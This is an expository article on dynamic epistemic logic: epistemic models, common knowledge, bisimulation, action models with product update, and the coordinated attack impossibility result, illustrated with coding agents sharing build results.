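# Tracking What AI Agents Know About Each Other with Dynamic Epistemic Logic: What Action Models Capture and How They Grow

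## What does it mean to say that a group of agents knows something?

Epistemic logic is the branch of logic about knowledge and belief. Its modern form comes mainly from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who proposed in 1962 that what an agent knows depends on which possible situations its information rules out. Economists and computer scientists took up the idea in the following decades. Markets, games and computer networks involve several parties with different information, and what one party should do often depends on what the others know, or on what they know about each other.

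Dynamic epistemic logic is the part of the field that deals with change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes it as the study of "modal logics of model change". It starts with a model of who knows what. When something happens, such as a public announcement or a private message, a fixed rule turns that model into a new one. The usual tool for messages that reach only some agents is the action model, devised by the logicians Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki. The subject has a new application in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read messages and tool results and decide what to do or say next. When several of them share a task, each may need to track what the others have heard.

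The old model and the new one are both epistemic models, and two agents are enough to explain what those are.

### Two agents and a build

Two coding agents, a and b, are working on the same program. Agent a has just run a build, which compiles the code and runs its tests. Both agents know that a has seen the result and that b has not. We write p for "a's build passed", which is true in this example.

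An epistemic model has three parts: a set of possible worlds, a relation for each agent that links the worlds the agent cannot tell apart, and a record of which basic facts hold at which world. A world is one complete way things might be, including what has happened so far. Here two worlds will do. In w the build passed, and in v it failed. Agent b cannot tell these apart, so b's relation links them. Agent a can, so a's relation links each world only to itself. The usual drawing leaves out the links from a world to itself, since every agent has those:

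```
   w: p  ———————— b ————————  v: not p
```

An agent knows a statement at a world when the statement is true at every world the agent cannot tell apart from that one. Logicians write K_a φ for "a knows φ", R_a for a's relation, and M, w ⊨ φ for "φ is true at world w of model M". The definition is then:

M, w ⊨ K_a φ if and only if M, t ⊨ φ for every world t that R_a links to w.

At w, K_a p is true because a's relation leads only to w, where p holds. K_b p is false because b's relation also leads to v, where p is false. K_b ¬p ("b knows that the build did not pass") is also false, because b's relation leads to w, where the build passed.

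Knowledge about knowledge needs no new definitions. For example, "b knows that a knows whether the build passed" is written K_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p), and we evaluate it from the inside out. At w, a knows p. At v, a's only link is to v itself, where p is false, so a knows ¬p there. The part in brackets is therefore true at both worlds. Those are the two worlds b considers possible at w, so the whole formula is true at w. By contrast, K_b K_a p, "b knows that a knows that the build passed", is false at w, because b has a link from w to v, where a does not know p.

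Both statements have modal depth 2. Modal depth is the number of levels of "a knows that b knows that..." in a statement. A basic fact has depth 0, "not" leaves the depth unchanged, "and" takes the larger of the two depths it joins, and each K adds one. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) shows that depth differs from length with the example of K_a(q ∧ K_b p), which has depth 2, and K_a q ∧ K_b p, which is equally long but has depth 1. The drawing above has only two worlds and a line, but it determines whether statements of every depth are true.

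Two worlds can have the same facts and differ only in what the agents know, so worlds do not correspond one to one with the rows of a truth table. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is going to be late for a job interview with Alice. He leaves a message asking his friend Carol to warn her. Carol does not get the message in time, so Alice does not know, but Bob cannot rule out that Carol reached her. A model of what Bob knows therefore needs two worlds where he is late, one where Alice knows it and one where she does not. Models grow largely because of pairs like this one.

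### Where the links come from

We took the links in the build example from the story, but that is not good enough for a real system. In the lecture notes *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, Sergot (2008) reports a common criticism of the possible-worlds approach, which is that nobody can say which states of a computer the worlds correspond to or what the relations are supposed to represent.

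*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives the standard answer, worked out for networks of processors. A run is a complete description of one execution of the system, from time 0 onwards, and a point is a run together with a time. At each point, every processor has a local history consisting of its initial state and the messages it has sent and received so far, in order, with clock readings if it has a clock. The system is the set of all possible runs.

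Points then serve as the possible worlds. Two points look the same to a processor when its local state is the same in both. The local state, which Halpern and Moses call the processor's "view", is everything the processor has available at that moment. The processor knows a statement at a point when the statement is true at every point, in any run, that looks the same to it.

Apply this to the build. Suppose that the two agents share a clock, so that neither confuses one moment with another, and that the system has two possible runs. Just after the build the local states are:

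| Run | World | Local state of a | Local state of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The build passes | w | log reads "passed" | no word from a |
| The build fails | v | log reads "failed" | no word from a |

The last column has the same entry twice, so b has a link between those two rows. The entries for a differ, so a has no link. The table already shows what the agents can tell apart, so nobody had to decide it separately.

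What one agent knows about another depends on which runs the modeller admits as possible. Agent b knows that a knows whether p only because a reads a result in both runs. Suppose we add two more runs, one where the build passes and one where it fails, and in each a crash wipes the log before a can read it. Agent b's local state is the same in all four runs, but in the two new ones a has no log and cannot tell a pass from a failure. So b no longer knows that a knows whether p, even in the original two runs, where the log still arrives safely and nothing about b has changed.

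On this account, an outside observer ascribes knowledge to agents. Halpern and Moses state that a processor need not be "aware" of what it knows in this sense, or perform any computation to know it. Sergot calls this a bird's-eye notion. Even a processor whose local state never changes "knows" every statement that is true at all points of the system, because those statements are true at all the points it cannot tell apart.

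This notion of knowledge is generous because it credits a processor with everything that follows from its history. Halpern and Moses do not present it as the only correct one, and they mention a stricter alternative, on which a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in a designated part of its storage. The generous notion is most useful for proving that something cannot be done, since a processor that could not act correctly even with all that knowledge cannot act correctly at all. It is much less useful for predicting what a processor will do.

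The modeller also has to decide what the local state contains. If it contains the full history, the agent has perfect recall and never loses a distinction it could once make. If it contains only what is currently in memory, two different pasts can lead to the same state, and the agent forgets which one happened.

Sergot works through a slightly larger case, in which a sender has to get one bit, a 0 or a 1, to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives, and the receiver waits for the bit and then sends acknowledgements forever. This gives six global states, three for each value of the bit: the receiver has nothing yet, the receiver has the bit, or the sender has an acknowledgement too. If the bit is 0 and an acknowledgement has arrived, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. The receiver does not know that the sender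 knows this, because the receiver's local state is the same as it was before any acknowledgement got through. In that earlier situation, the sender's local state is the same as when the receiver had nothing. So one of the receiver's links followed by one of the sender's leads to a state where the receiver does not know the bit.

Sameness of local state has a tidy structure. Every point looks the same as itself. If one point looks the same as another, the reverse is true, and two points that look the same as a third look the same as each other. Mathematicians call such a relation an equivalence relation. Together with the definition of knowledge it yields a set of principles that logicians call S5. In plain words:

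- What an agent knows is true.
- An agent knows every logical truth, and everything that follows from what it knows.
- If an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.
- If an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) calls the requirements of this reading very stringent. For example, an agent with a large number in memory "knows" its prime factors, however long the calculation would take, because the factors are the same in every world where the number is the same. This reading is hard to believe as an account of human knowledge, but it is nearly true by definition as an account of what information a local state contains. Whether it suits AI agents depends on what one can count as their local state.

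### Everyone knows, together they know, it is common knowledge

There is more than one thing that "the group knows φ" could mean. Halpern and Moses arrange the possibilities in a hierarchy.

Everyone knows φ, written E φ, when each member knows it. With two agents, E φ is K_a φ ∧ K_b φ.

The group has distributed knowledge of φ, written D φ, when someone with all the members' information combined would know φ. A world stays possible for the group only if no member can rule it out. In the build example, D p is true at w because a already knows p. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give a clearer example. Alice and Betty each have a daughter, and each girl is at either the playground or the library. Each girl has promised to ring her mother if she is at the playground without the other. Neither girl rings, so Alice can conclude that if her own daughter is at the playground, Betty's is too, and Betty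 can conclude the converse. Neither mother knows that the girls are together, but the two of them would know it as soon as they talked.

Common knowledge, written C φ, is the strongest notion. Everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. With E² φ for E E φ, E³ φ for E E E φ, and so on, the definition is an infinite conjunction:

C φ = E φ ∧ E² φ ∧ E³ φ ∧ ...

Nobody could check this item by item. But E φ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every world one step away along some agent's link, and E² φ when φ is true at every world two steps away, where the two steps may follow different agents' links. So C φ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every world reachable from it in any finite number of steps, along any agent's links. We can test for common knowledge by starting at the actual world, following every link, marking each world we reach,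 and checking whether φ holds at all the marked worlds. In a finite model this search ends. With n worlds, no shortest route takes more than n − 1 steps, so levels of E beyond n − 1 add nothing.

On the build example, at w, the three notions come out as follows:

| Notion | Worlds where φ must be true | p | "a knows whether p" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge, D φ | those that every agent's relation links to w | yes | yes |
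| Everyone knows, E φ | those that at least one agent's relation links to w | no | yes |
| Common knowledge, C φ | those in reach of w by any chain of links | no | yes |

The last column gives an exact meaning to the remark that both agents know how things stand. At both w and v, a knows whether p and b does not. No chain of links leads to any other world, so this fact is common knowledge.

The levels between E and C can matter in practice. The standard example is a puzzle about children with mud on their foreheads, each of whom can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Let m be "at least one forehead is muddy", and suppose that only Alice and Bob are muddy. Both know m, since each can see the other. But Alice cannot rule out that she is clean, and if she were, Bob would see no mud and would not know m. So E m is true but E² m is false, because following one of Alice's links and then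 one of Bob's leads to a world where everybody is clean. Their father now announces m to all the children together. Every child already knew m, but now it is common knowledge. If he then asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy, Alice and Bob both say no the first time, and each can work out from the other's "no" that their own forehead is muddy. Halpern and Moses observe that the information would not have helped if he had told each child separately without the others noticing. With k muddy children, Eᵏ m is the lowest level that lets the muddy ones work out that they are muddy.

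Not everyone agrees that the infinite hierarchy captures what people mean when they call a fact public. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, prefer an older account by the philosopher David Lewis, based on what the members of a group have reason to believe. The hierarchy remains the standard definition for computer systems, partly because of results that follow from it, such as Halpern and Moses's proof that messages cannot create new common knowledge if any of them might fail to arrive.

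### When two worlds are duplicates

Different modellers may draw different models of the same situation. Suppose that a's build can run on either of two servers whenever it passes, and that a modeller who likes detail includes both cases. Agent a can see from its log which server it was. Agent b can see nothing. The model now has three worlds:

```
   w1: p  ———— b ————  w2: p  ———— b ————  v: not p
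```

Agent b's relation also links w1 and v, but drawings omit links that follow from the others. If the only basic fact in the language is p, with no symbol for the server, w1 and w2 are duplicates, because at both the same facts hold, a knows p, and b is equally uncertain.

Bisimulation makes "duplicate" precise. A bisimulation matches worlds of two models, or worlds within the same model, so that the actual worlds are paired and three conditions hold. *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (Bolander and Burigana, 2024) calls these conditions atom, forth and back. Atom requires matched worlds to agree on all basic facts. Forth requires that if an agent's link leads from the first of two matched worlds to some world, a link of the same agent leads from the second to a match for that world. Back requires the same in the other direction. Here, w1 and w2 are matched with the old w, and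 v with the old v. In both models, agent a's links go from each world to itself, and b's links lead from every world to a p-world and to a ¬p-world. All three conditions hold, so the two models are bisimilar.

Two finite models are bisimilar exactly when the same statements about the agents' knowledge are true in both, however deeply the statements are nested. Merging duplicate worlds therefore doesn't change which of these statements are true. The merged model, called the contraction, has one world for each set of duplicates. It links two worlds for an agent wherever that agent's relation linked some members of the two sets. The contraction is a smallest model bisimilar to the original, and here it is the two-world model again.

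Two worlds that agree on the facts can't always be merged. In the earlier example of four runs where a crash might wipe a's log, p is true in two worlds, one with the log intact and one with it wiped. Agent a has a link from the wiped-log world to a world where the build failed, but its only link from the intact-log world is back to that same world. The forth condition therefore fails and both worlds have to stay. This is the right result, because a knows p only in the world where the log is intact.

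Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that bisimilar models agree on what each agent knows and on common knowledge, but may disagree on distributed knowledge, which is what the agents would know if they pooled their information. Suppose a and b each hold a random bit that the other cannot see, and let p now be "the two bits are different". There are four worlds, one for each pair of bits. Neither agent knows whether p is true, but they would if they pooled their information. If the language has no symbols for the bits themselves, the two worlds where p is true are duplicates, and so are the two where it is false. The contraction therefore has only two worlds, and neither agent can tell them apart. Pooling doesn't help in that model, because neither agent can rule out a world for the other. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also give a stricter kind of matching that preserves distributed knowledge.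 It compares the exact set of agents who cannot tell two worlds apart, whereas ordinary bisimulation looks at one agent at a time, and it distinguishes the four-world model from the two-world model.

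## How does an action model represent a message?

The two-world model of the build describes a single moment, so it is out of date once a tells b the result. Halpern and Moses would get the next model from a list, drawn up in advance, of every run the system might have. In *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999) instead compute it from the current model and a description of what has just happened.

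An action model has to allow for agents who are unsure what happened. For example, an agent that sees an encrypted message go to agent b knows that b has read one of several things, but not which. Baltag and colleagues noticed that this is the same kind of uncertainty as not knowing which world is actual, so they represent it the same way, with possible events in place of possible worlds. Earlier systems could handle public announcements and completely secret ones, but action models also cover cases in between, such as when an outsider suspects something.

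### Events, links and preconditions

An action model has three parts:

- a finite set of events, which are the things that might be happening;
- a relation for each agent, which links the events that agent cannot tell apart;
- a precondition for each event, which is the statement that must be true in a world for the event to be able to happen there.

We also mark which event actually happens. A precondition can be about knowledge as well as facts. For instance, b can truthfully report "I don't know whether the build passed" only in a world where ¬K_b p ∧ ¬K_b ¬p is true.

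The precondition also carries the content of a message, which has no separate place in an action model. If b can read a truthful "passed" only in worlds where the build passed, anyone who knows that b read "passed" can rule out all other worlds.

Product update combines an epistemic model M with an action model A. The new model, M ⊗ A, follows three rules:

- **Worlds.** The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) where w is a world of M, e is an event of A, and the precondition of e is true at w.
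- **Links.** An agent's relation links (w, e) to (w′, e′) if and only if it links w to w′ in M and e to e′ in A.
- **Facts.** A basic fact is true at (w, e) if and only if it was true at w.

The new actual world is the old one paired with the event that really happened. The rule for links assumes, as Baltag and colleagues state, that an agent's uncertainty about the world is independent of its uncertainty about the event, except that some combinations are impossible. Two pairs look alike to an agent only when both their worlds and their events look alike to it. An agent that could tell w from w′ before the update can therefore still tell any pair containing w from any pair containing w′, so product update gives every agent perfect recall.

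### A broadcast and a sealed message

Let a third agent, c, join the project. Like b, c has not seen the result of the build:

```
   w: p  ———————— b, c ————————  v: not p
```

Suppose that agent a posts "the build passed" on a channel that all three agents read, and that they all know that everyone reads it. The action model has one event, *posted*, with precondition p, and each agent's relation links that event only to itself. The update keeps the pair (w, *posted*) and drops (v, *posted*) because p is false at v. The new model has only one world, and p is true there, so p is now common knowledge.

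Preconditions apply to the old model, not the new one, so posting a statement can make it false. Suppose a posts "the build passed, and b doesn't know it". The statement is true at w before the post, and again only w survives. But b now knows that the build passed, so the statement is false. Logicians call statements of this form Moore sentences.

Next, suppose that a sends b the result in an encrypted message instead. Agent c sees it arrive and knows that it gives the result, but cannot read it. There are two events: *passed*, in which b reads "passed", with precondition p, and *failed*, in which b reads "failed", with precondition ¬p. Agents a and b can tell the two apart and c cannot. Of the four possible pairs, two meet the preconditions:

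```
   (w, passed): p  ———————— c ————————  (v, failed): not p
```

Agent b's link between w and v disappears because b has no link between *passed* and *failed*. Agent c's link stays because c has links between both pairs. At (w, *passed*), b knows p. Agent c does not, but c now knows that b knows whether p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a semi-private announcement. The model still has two worlds, and only the links have changed.

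### A message that may be lost

Velázquez, Castañeda and Rosenblueth (2021), in *Communication Pattern Models*, work through the case of an unreliable channel. In their version a wants to attack at dawn or at noon and b has to learn which, but the build will serve just as well. We can leave c out of it. Agent a sends b the result, and the message either arrives or disappears:

| Event | Precondition | Resulting worlds |
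|---|---|---|
| *passed*: b reads "passed" | p | (w, *passed*) |
| *failed*: b reads "failed" | ¬p | (v, *failed*) |
| *lost*: nothing reaches b | none, it can always happen | (w, *lost*), (v, *lost*) |

Agent b can tell all three events apart, since b either reads one of the two messages or gets nothing. Agent a cannot tell whether the message arrived, so a's relation links all three. It may seem wrong to link *passed* with *failed* for a, who knows what the message was. The link does no harm, because a can already tell w from v. Two worlds and three events have given four worlds, in a chain:

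```
   (w, passed) ——— a ——— (w, lost) ——— b ——— (v, lost) ——— a ——— (v, failed)
```

If the build passed and the message arrived, the actual world is the one on the left. In that world, b knows p, but a does not know that b knows p, because a's link leads to a world where b received nothing. Agent b also knows that a does not know that b knows p.

Velázquez and colleagues show that an action model with only two events, "the message arrived" and "the message was lost", cannot represent b learning the message's content. The arrival event would have to be possible whether the build passed or failed, so its precondition would be p ∨ ¬p, which is always true. Product update again gives four worlds. Because b cannot tell w from v, and the same arrival event can occur in both, b's relation links the two worlds where the message arrived. In this model, b receives the message but does not learn whether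 the build passed.

The same thing happens with more contents. Suppose that a's message can have any of x contents, where x is at least 2, and that b initially can't tell the x corresponding worlds apart. When the message arrives, b must learn its content. Because b's relation links all the old worlds to each other and every event to itself, b learns the content only if the arrival event's precondition is true in only one of those worlds. Each content therefore needs its own arrival event, which makes x events. None of these can also represent the loss, because b learns the content from each of them and learns nothing from a loss. The minimum is therefore x + 1 events. A ten-bit status code, with 1,024 possible values, needs 1,025 events for one message on one unreliable channel.

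An action model can always have more events than it needs. We could split *lost* into "lost after a pass" and "lost after a failure", with preconditions p and ¬p, and link the two for b. The resulting epistemic model would be the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *More on action models and the Logic of Epistemic Actions* counts two action models as equivalent when they can happen in the same epistemic models and always give bisimilar results. Equivalent action models can therefore have different numbers of events.

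*Logics for Epistemic Actions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 2022, mostly written in 2004) separates the shape of an action from its content. Its "action signature" consists of the events and links, with a blank for each precondition. One signature covers every public announcement, and another covers every lossy answer to a yes-or-no question. This saves the modeller some work, but a lossy message with x possible contents still needs a signature with x + 1 blanks. Velázquez and colleagues instead record who received a message from whom and leave the content out of the events.

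### A message that nobody else notices

Now bring c back, and make the channel reliable again. Agent a tells b the result over a private line, and it never crosses c's mind that this could happen. There are two events: *passed*, as before, and *nothing*, which can happen in any world. Agents a and b can tell them apart. Agent c takes either one to be *nothing*. So c's relation leads from *passed* to *nothing*, but does not lead back, and does not lead from *passed* to itself. With one-way links like this, a table is clearer than a drawing:

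| World | p | a's links lead to | b's links lead to | c's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w, *passed*) | true | itself | itself | (w, *nothing*), (v, *nothing*) |
| (w, *nothing*) | true | itself | (w, *nothing*), (v, *nothing*) | (w, *nothing*), (v, *nothing*) |
| (v, *nothing*) | false | itself | (w, *nothing*), (v, *nothing*) | (w, *nothing*), (v, *nothing*) |

The last two rows are a copy of the old model, and c's links lead only to those rows. In both worlds, b does not know whether the build passed. So at (w, *passed*), the actual world, the formula "c knows that b does not know p" is true, although b does know p. Knowledge cannot be false, so we have to read K_c as "c believes" here.

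The false belief comes entirely from c's one-way link. A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy implies that if every relation in the epistemic model and the action model is an equivalence relation, so is every relation in the updated model. A relation that links two situations whenever an agent's local state is the same in both is always an equivalence relation. Agent c's local state is the same whether or not the message went out, so on Halpern and Moses's account c could not rule out that b had been told, and would have no false belief. To give c a false belief, the modeller has to assume that c overlooks a possibility that really exists.

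Suppose that b now announces to everyone, "I know the result." Only (w, *passed*) survives, and all of c's links led to worlds that are gone, so c has no possible worlds left. By the definition of K, c then believes every statement, including contradictions, since none of them fails in any world c considers possible. Baltag and colleagues call this an anomaly in their own example, where a child sleeps through a conversation between two others. It is one reason they are interested in outsiders who suspect something. Other versions of dynamic epistemic logic let an agent revise a belief that turns out to be wrong, but plain product update does not.

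Suspicion solves the problem here. Suppose c thinks a may have told b the result, and everybody knows this. The events are *passed*, *failed* and *nothing*, and c cannot tell them apart. The update gives four worlds, all of which c considers possible. When b announces "I know the result", this eliminates the two worlds where *nothing* occurred. Agent c then knows that b was told the result, but still doesn't know what it is.

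The action model needs more events if a and b wrongly believe that c has noticed nothing. Baltag and colleagues use four. In two of them, c suspects that a message was sent, and either it was or nothing happened. The other two are the same message and non-event as a and b imagine them, with c suspecting nothing. Applying this action model to a puzzle with seven worlds produces 24 worlds.

Baltag and colleagues admit that it is often difficult to turn an informal description of an event into an action model, and that their own five-event model of an openly suspicious outsider was the last of several versions.

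### Events that change facts

So far, messages have changed what the agents know and left the build alone. Agents also do things, and Baltag and colleagues left such events out mainly for simplicity. In the version now in use, which van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi introduced in 2006, each event also has postconditions. For an event e and a basic fact q, the postcondition is a formula, post(e, q), and the rule for facts becomes:

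q is true at (w, e) if and only if post(e, q) was true at w.

If e does not change q, post(e, q) is q. If e flips a light switch and q means "the light is on", post(e, q) is ¬q, so flipping the switch twice restores the original state.

In the coding example, let q be "the new version is live", which is initially false. A script releases the new version if the build passed and otherwise does nothing, and all the agents know that the script has run. An action model can represent this with one event that has no precondition and has p as the postcondition for q. Afterwards, q is true in world w and false in world v. Agent b still cannot tell the two worlds apart, so b does not know whether the new version is live. But b does know that it is live if and only if the build passed.

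Postconditions matter most in epistemic planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal, which may include what agents know. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) uses product update to take the planner from one state to the next. A planner often cannot choose which event will happen. For example, it can send a message but cannot make it arrive. The definition therefore allows several "designated" events instead of one. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) explains these as the events that are really taking place from an outside observer's point of view. If a message about a build might be lost, and the planner knows the build passed, the designated events would be *passed* and *lost*.

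### Two messages as one

Two action models in a row, A and then B, have the same effect as a single one, their composition A ∘ B. Its events are the pairs (e, f) of an event from A and an event from B, and an agent's relation links two pairs if it links both their first members and their second members. The precondition takes more care. The second event has to be possible after the first has happened, so the precondition of (e, f) is

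pre(e) ∧ [A, e] pre(f),

where [A, e] φ means "if e can happen, then φ is true after it". Baltag and colleagues show that updating with A and then B gives the same model as updating once with A ∘ B, apart from the names of the worlds: ((w, e), f) becomes (w, (e, f)).

Take the lossy message again, and suppose that b acknowledges it over the same bad channel. The second action model has two events. In *ack*, a receives an acknowledgement, which can happen only if b knows whether the build passed. In *no ack*, a receives nothing, which can always happen. Agent a can tell these apart and b cannot. The composition has 3 × 2 = 6 events. One of them, (*lost*, *ack*), cannot happen in this example, because after *lost* b does not know the result and so has nothing to acknowledge. The other five give six worlds:

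```
   (w, passed, ack) —— b —— (w, passed, no ack) —— a —— (w, lost, no ack)

|

b

|
   (v, failed, ack) —— b —— (v, failed, no ack) —— a —— (v, lost, no ack)
```

These match the six global states that Sergot lists for a sender, a receiver and one bit, with the same links between them. Sergot got them by comparing local states, whereas here they come from multiplication with two small action models.

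The order of composition matters. Agent b can announce "I don't know the result", and agent a can then post the result. They can't do this in the reverse order, because a's post makes the precondition of b's announcement false. The number of events also multiplies with each message added to the composition.

### Turning "afterwards" into "now"

To find out whether b will know p after an event, one can build the updated model and look. There is also a way to answer the question from the current model alone, by rewriting the statement. The rules for this are called reduction axioms. There are four, and we can write [e] for [A, e] when it is clear which action model we mean:

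1. [e] q ↔ (pre(e) → q), for a basic fact q
2. [e] ¬φ ↔ (pre(e) → ¬[e] φ)
3. [e] (φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ([e] φ ∧ [e] ψ)
4. [e] K_a φ ↔ (pre(e) → the conjunction of K_a [f] φ for every event f that a's relation links to e)

With postconditions, the q on the right of the first axiom becomes post(e, q). The fourth axiom is the key one, because it reduces what a knows after e to what a knows before it. After e, the worlds that a cannot tell from the actual one are pairs (w′, f), where w′ looks like the actual world to a and f looks like e. So a knows φ after e exactly when, for each such f, a already knows that φ would be true if f happened.

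Apply this to the lossy message, starting with "after b reads 'passed', b knows p". Agent b can tell *passed* from the other events, so the conjunction in the fourth axiom has one member:

[*passed*] K_b p ↔ (p → K_b [*passed*] p) ↔ (p → K_b (p → p))

The last formula is about the present, and it is always true because b knows every logical truth. So b is guaranteed to know p after reading the message.

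The answer for a is different. Let the question be whether, after b reads "passed", a knows that b knows p. Agent a cannot tell the three events apart, so the fourth axiom gives three conditions. If p is true now, a must know now that b would know p after *passed*, that b would know p after *failed*, and that b would know p after *lost*. The first holds automatically, as we have just seen. The third reduces to K_a K_b p, since b learns nothing from a loss. The second follows from the third. What remains is

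[*passed*] K_a K_b p ↔ (p → K_a K_b p).

So even when the message arrives, a ends up knowing that b knows p only if a knew it before sending.

Each use of an axiom moves [e] past one symbol, until it reaches the basic facts and disappears. Proving that this process always ends takes some work, because preconditions can themselves contain statements about other events. Baltag and colleagues give the proof in a separate appendix. So any statement about what agents know after an event, nested to any depth, has an equivalent that mentions no events.

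This reduction fails for common knowledge. Baltag and colleagues prove that some statements of the form "after p is announced, it is common knowledge that q" have no equivalent in the language without announcements, even if that language has a common knowledge operator, C. C covers every chain of links in the current model, but only the chains that run entirely through p-worlds remain after the announcement, and C cannot express that restriction. Van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi added an operator that can, "common knowledge relative to p", which makes public announcements reducible again.

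## Can messages make anything common knowledge?

When agent a sends b the result over an unreliable channel, a does not find out whether b received it. If b acknowledges the message, b does not find out whether the acknowledgement arrived. This regress is called the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalized in 1978. It was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable, according to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026).

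Two divisions of an army are camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. If both attack at the same time, they will win, and if only one attacks, it will lose. Their generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too, and if no message gets through, neither attacks. How many successful trips does the messenger have to make?

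No number of delivered messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose k + 1 were enough under some plan. The sender of the last message would attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone under the plan, the other must attack even if that message is lost, so k messages would also be enough. Repeating the argument brings the number down to zero, but with zero messages nobody attacks.

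### The impossibility theorem

Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to common knowledge. They first show that under any correct plan, the generals have common knowledge of the attack when they attack. Let ψ be "both generals are attacking". General A's decision depends only on A's local state, so if A attacks at one point, A also attacks at every point that looks the same to A. Because the plan is correct, B attacks at all those points too, so A knows ψ. The same argument shows that B knows ψ. Links from a point where ψ is true therefore lead only to other points where ψ is true, which makes ψ common knowledge.

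They then prove that messages cannot produce this common knowledge if delivery is not guaranteed. Delivery is not guaranteed when messages can stop arriving at any time and an agent that has heard nothing for a while cannot rule out that nobody else has heard anything either. Take any run r and time t, and let r⁻ be a run with the same starting conditions and clock readings in which no message has arrived by t. The theorem is that a fact is common knowledge at t in r if and only if it is common knowledge at t in r⁻.

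The proof removes messages one at a time:

1. Take the last message that arrived in r before t, and suppose that b received it. Some other agent, a, has heard nothing since, so there is a run r′ in which that message never arrived and a's local state at t is the same as in r.
2. Agent a's relation therefore links the two runs at time t, so exactly the same points are in reach from both. Common knowledge depends only on which points are in reach, so r and r′ agree about what is common knowledge.
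3. Fewer messages arrived in r′ than in r. Repeat the step until there are none left.

The generals do not attack when no message arrives, so in that case they have no common knowledge of an attack. The theorem implies that they do not have it in any other case either, so the only correct plan is never to attack.

Some facts can still be common knowledge in such a system. If all the agents can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock, whether or not they send any messages.

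### The acknowledgement chain

Action models give the same result. Agent a sends b the result of the build, b acknowledges it, a acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on up to n messages. Each agent replies only if the previous message arrived. Let w0 be the world where the build passed and nothing arrived, w1 the world where the build passed and only the first message arrived, and so on. The worlds v0, v1 and so on are the same for a failed build. For one, two and three messages, product update gives:

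```
   n = 1:                  w1 —a— w0 —b— v0 —a— v1

   n = 2:          w2 —b— w1 —a— w0 —b— v0 —a— v1 —b— v2

   n = 3:  w3 —a— w2 —b— w1 —a— w0 —b— v0 —a— v1 —b— v2 —a— v3
```

The first two are the four-world and six-world models from the previous section. For the third message we need an action model with two events. In *received*, b gets the message. Its precondition is that a knows that b knows whether the build passed, because a replies only after getting b's acknowledgement. In *nothing*, b gets no message, which can always happen. Agent b can tell these events apart, but a cannot. Eight of the twelve world-event pairs meet the preconditions, because *nothing* can happen in all six worlds but *received* only in w2 and v2. The two new worlds, w3 and v3, extend the chain at each end. Agent a's relation links w3 to w2 because a cannot tell whether its last message arrived.

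Each further message can likewise arrive only in the two end worlds, so it adds one world at each end. After n messages, there are n + 1 worlds for each result of the build. The number of worlds therefore grows linearly here, but it can grow exponentially when messages do not depend on each other.

From the world where all n messages arrived, it takes n steps to reach w0, where none arrived, and one more to reach v0, where the build failed. So Eⁿ p is true and Eⁿ⁺¹ p is false. With one message delivered, everyone knows that the build passed. With two, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and each further message adds one level. But however large n is, the world where all n messages arrived is still connected to w0, so whatever is common knowledge there is also common knowledge at w0, as the theorem requires.

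Two parties can have the same difficulty without sending messages. In *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, Farestam and Gurov (2025) describe a human pressing buttons on an alarm clock that does not show whether the alarm is on. An AI assistant can read the clock's state but cannot see which button the human pressed. "Reset" always turns the alarm off, and the other button toggles it between on and off. If the alarm was on and the human presses "reset", the human knows that it is now off. The AI also knows that the alarm is off, but it cannot tell which button turned it off, so it does not know that the human knows. Farestam and Gurov prove that the two never have common knowledge that the alarm is off, however many times in a row the human presses "reset".

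### Why everyone has to learn it at once

Even if every message is sure to arrive, common knowledge can still be out of reach, because all members of the group have to gain it at the same moment, each through a change in local state. When a fact is common knowledge, each member knows that it is. If some member b's local state did not change at the moment the fact became common knowledge, b would already have known that it was common knowledge. Since only true things can be known, the fact would already have been common knowledge before that moment.

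Halpern and Moses use an example of two processors joined by a communication link to show what goes wrong. The same example works with our two agents. Every message from a to b arrives either immediately or exactly one second later, and both agents know this. At noon, agent a sends b a message that does not include the time.

- Agent b may not have the message until one second past noon. Only then does a know that b knows its content.
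- When b gets the message, b cannot tell whether it took a second or no time, so a may have only just sent it. Agent b has to wait one second before knowing that a knows that b knows.
- That second may not be over until two seconds past noon, so a has to wait until then to be sure that b has reached this stage.

Every further round of "a knows that b knows" takes another second. After an hour there are 3,600 rounds, and still no common knowledge.

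Uncertainty about the delay, rather than the delay itself, prevents common knowledge. If messages always took exactly one second, the content of a message sent at noon would be common knowledge one second later. The same would be true if the agents shared a clock and the message included the words "sent at noon", because both would know it must have arrived by then. If there is no upper limit on the delay, the impossibility theorem applies in full, even if every message eventually arrives.

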